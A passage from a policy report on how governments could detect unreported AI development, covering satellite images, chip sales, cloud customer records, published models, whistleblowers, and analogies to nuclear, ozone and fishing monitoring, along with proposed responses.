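| Satellite images and power data | Companies in non-parties; large state sites | About 10,000 H100-equivalents and up | Does not show what the chips are doing |
| Chip sales and customs records | Companies in non-parties; state buyers | Tens of thousands of chips | Loses track of chips after resale |
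| Cloud customer records | Small, open-weight and foreign developers that rent chips | Hundreds of chips | Covers only rented chips, and mostly in parties |
| Published models | Open-weight developers; decentralised networks | Any size | Comes after training |
| Insiders and intelligence | State and military projects | Depends on the people involved | Patchy and hard to check |

### Satellite images and power demand

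Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling towers to work out when Huawei's buildings at Horinger began running. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in some images, and a working tower can give off visible vapour. Images from March 2026 showed vapour above one building but none above another, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational.

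Analysts recognise an AI data centre by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. They use the number and size of the fans to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and use that to estimate its power and number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But the method gave an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because the analysts had misidentified the cooling equipment.

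Images can also show whether a company is telling the truth. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at a 100-megawatt data centre it was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15.

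In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at known sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, citing an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. The two findings are compatible, because recognising a data centre in a chosen image is easier than searching a whole country for one. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, and an intelligence agency may be able to do better.

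A 10-megawatt data centre, enough for about 10,000 H100s, usually has cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1-megawatt data centre has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass the EU threshold in about 23 days at 50% utilisation in 16-bit format. One with 1,000 could perform 3.9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3. A search of satellite images could therefore miss a site that could train a model that was near the frontier two years ago.

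This limit will also get worse over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in chips' computing power per watt. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 65,000 H100-equivalents after four years. At the slower rate assumed in the projections to 2030, an increase of a third each year, it would hold about 31,000.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding unreported developers. A large data centre draws power steadily, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Power data can narrow a search or confirm a suspicion. However, a monitor usually needs the electricity company's cooperation to get the data, and a non-party has no reason to order the company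 to cooperate.

Public tracking has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If it covered the same share of the 3.8 million H100-equivalents that reports would miss without China, about 2 million would still have no known location. The true number is probably higher, because most of the sites in the database are American. Epoch AI also warns that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a great deal of capacity, and that it often doesn't know who is using a site.

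### Chip sales and customs records

Chips are sold before they are installed, so sales records can reveal computing capacity that satellites miss. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its data on chip owners starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among them, and checks the result against each company's capital spending.

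Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the total. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, though it is not evidence that such a cluster exists.

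Customs records can show that a country is importing more chips than its known data centres need. Wasil and colleagues suggest also following chips after delivery, as the US State Department does with weapons under its Blue Lantern programme. Officials check some deals before granting a licence, before the goods leave and after they arrive. Without such checks, a record shows only where a chip first went, and the smuggling cases described earlier show that it may be somewhere else a year later.

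These records are most useful for finding companies and state laboratories in countries that import their chips. They are less useful for China, because a chip that Huawei makes and sells at home never crosses a border. They also don't help find a developer that fine-tunes a published model on a few hundred second-hand chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that monitors should concentrate on chips rather than buildings. A group of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Hundreds of data centres are larger than that, and most of them do little AI work. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, so monitors could follow each new chip from the factory, though they would still have to find the roughly 20 million already sold. Documents from other suppliers could help them find these, because a data centre contains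 many specialised components besides its chips.

### Cloud customer records

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long. They could identify developers too small to find by satellite, including start-ups and open-weight developers with no data centre of their own. They could also identify companies from non-party countries that rent chips in a party country, as Tencent does in Japan.

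A customer might divide a large training run into smaller jobs so that none of them appears to need a report. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concluded that a cloud company could probably notice this among its own customers. Recognising one project spread across several cloud companies would require those companies to compare records, and they guard their customer lists closely.

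Little of this information now reaches governments. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that no provider was known to have told the public or the American government how much computing power its Chinese customers use. The licensing rule of November 2026 may change this for the largest rentals. Cloud records will never cover a military laboratory that uses its own machines, and other governments will see Alibaba's records of its Chinese customers only if Beijing shares them.

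### Published models

Open-weight developers are the easiest of the four groups to find, because they announce their own work. Decentralised networks have also been easy to find so far, since the projects described earlier recruited contributors in public and published their results. Public announcements can reveal a model of any size, although a small one may go unnoticed among the 2,500 uploaded to Hugging Face every day.

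Tracing a model back to the chips that trained it is harder. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) was the only well-known developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's AI chips, although the press has widely reported that DeepSeek uses them too. An analyst can test what an impressive new model does but often can't tell whether it was trained in a known data centre.

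Published models also reveal almost nothing about military projects, and they appear only after training has ended.

### Insiders and intelligence

People who work on a project can reveal things that satellites can't, including what the chips are used for. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers together received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million to settle the case in 2016.

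The programme depends on a court that can fine the company and a law that protects the employee. Neither exists for someone who works in a secret laboratory in a non-party. A developer that no reporting duty covers has also broken no law, so its staff may see nothing to report.

Intelligence agencies can do more, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already relies on them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that the IAEA finds suspicious sites mainly through tips from national intelligence services, and that nothing else could replace those tips. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the combination of the IAEA and national intelligence kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War.

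MIRI expects a similar combination of supplier audits, satellite images, power data, inspections and whistleblowers to make large AI projects hard to hide. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* examines training spread over many small sites and finds it "highly unlikely that an evader could keep such an operation secret". Both claims concern the strict treaty described earlier, so they are much less reassuring about a system that only collects company reports, or about a state that never joined the treaty.

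### Four attempts to find what nobody declared

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect the nuclear material it declared, but it also ran a secret weapons programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), inspectors later found more than 20. They had information from a defector, and the UN Security Council had given them unusually broad powers that Iraq had to accept after losing the war.

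The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A country that adopts it must declare more of its nuclear activities, admit inspectors to more places at short notice, and let them take environmental samples. More than 140 countries had protocols in force by 2025, but adoption is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

In 2002 American intelligence agencies made the opposite mistake, judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. By March 2003 the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence of this, and nobody found such a programme after the invasion. A monitoring body that relied on tips about secret AI projects would need some way to rule out suspected projects as well as confirm them.

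Unreported AI development would be harder to detect than nuclear weapons work. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth years later, but a data centre that has finished a training run looks the same as one that has spent the time answering questions. Iraq had also broken its commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its case is better evidence about cheating than about developers with no duty to report.

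North Korea's nuclear tests are a better match, because the country never signed the test-ban treaty. The treaty's seismic stations detected all six tests between 2006 and 2017, with magnitudes ranging from about 4.1 for the first to 6.1 for the last. Radioactive gas can prove that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone can't, but the network could link gas to only two of the tests. The gas reached a station in Canada two weeks after the 2006 test and one in Japan 55 days after the February 2013 test.

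AI training has no equivalent signal. It produces heat and uses electricity, but so does running a chatbot, and no sensor in another country can tell the two apart. A network of sensors could at best locate data centers.

Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010, and they reported almost none afterwards. Montzka and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2018 that annual emissions had nonetheless risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. A year later, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

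The stations could identify provinces but not factories. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to foam manufacturers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using the gas. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Global totals for CFC-11 emissions exposed a gap that national reports had hidden. Comparing chip sales with the number of chips in known data centres could expose a similar gap. CFC-11 has no natural source and stays in the air for decades, so scientists could measure the total accurately and had years to find the cause. The world total for AI chips, by contrast, is uncertain by millions. The rise in CFC-11 emissions also took six years to discover, whereas a developer outside any reporting duty might need only seven months to match the leader.

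Counting fishing boats comes closest to directly measuring what a reporting system misses. Many large vessels broadcast their positions over a public tracking system, but the rules differ between countries and some crews switch the equipment off. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues compared those broadcasts with satellite radar images from 2017 to 2021 and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that 72% to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. Like developers with no duty to report, many of the untracked boats were breaking no law.

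Analysts could apply the same method to AI by comparing the data centres they find with those that companies have reported. Their count would be less complete, because a small data centre among similar buildings is harder to spot than a steel ship on empty water. Radar also shows that a boat is present but not what it has caught. This limitation is more serious for AI, since a data centre may be doing no training at all.

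### Three responses to what stays hidden

Governments could extend the reporting duty from developers to chip holders, the companies and institutions that own or operate AI chips. Their reports would then include developers that rent chips from them, even those that are foreign or below the compute thresholds. If this cut the unreported share of capacity in participating countries from 10% to 2%, the total share missed by an arrangement without China would fall from 19% to 12%.

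The number of chip holders would be manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, most of them not built for AI. Even 30,000 is only 1% of the number of models on Hugging Face, which is 3 million. A government could also extend the duty abroad, because it can regulate its own companies' foreign sites. Richardson and colleagues describe how data centre operators could keep records, check what AI companies say about their use of computing power, and enforce rules. Among the investments they could link to an American or Chinese operator, all were American in 26 of the countries they studied and all were Chinese in eight.

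A chip holder can report how many chips a customer used, but not necessarily what for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres keep a register of what their chips do, and that inspectors check it by rerunning some of the work. This would need a computing facility that both sides trusted with their secrets, and most such methods are years from being ready. Governments would also be tempted to exempt their military machines again, and a duty on chip holders in party countries would not cover chips that Chinese companies own and operate in China.

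A second option is to deny chips to non-parties, as in the coalition argument discussed earlier. The big advantage is that nobody has to find the developer first. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking new chips from the factory and refusing to transfer them outside the system would keep working even as dangerous training needed fewer chips, because monitors track each chip individually. As a last resort, governments could halt production, since so few factories make the chips.

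Denying chips to non-parties does not remove the ones they already have, and better methods make those chips more useful every year. In the worked estimate, an embargo delayed the leading Chinese company by only three months at the central rate of progress. An embargo could also make the blind spot harder to measure, because buyers may turn from legal sales, which leave a record, to smugglers or domestic factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that wider export controls could speed up China's own chip production.

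Governments could instead accept that they will miss some developers and prepare society for what those developers' models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will be held to the slower pace at which people and organisations change. Better-protected software, faster detection of disease outbreaks and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would help whether a dangerous model came from a reporting company, a military laboratory or someone who had downloaded the weights. There may be no alternative for published models, because nobody can recall them.

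The main objection is that some defences take longer to build than the models they are meant to stop. Even a prompt software repair can come too late, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. New vaccines and hospital capacity take far longer, and open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best public ones. Resilience also doesn't address a government's fear that a rival is secretly building something stronger, which is one of the main reasons to want a monitoring agreement.

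Reports from the leading companies would make these defences more useful, because defenders could start work as soon as a leader found a dangerous capability. At the central estimate for a Chinese company outside the arrangement, they would have about seven months.
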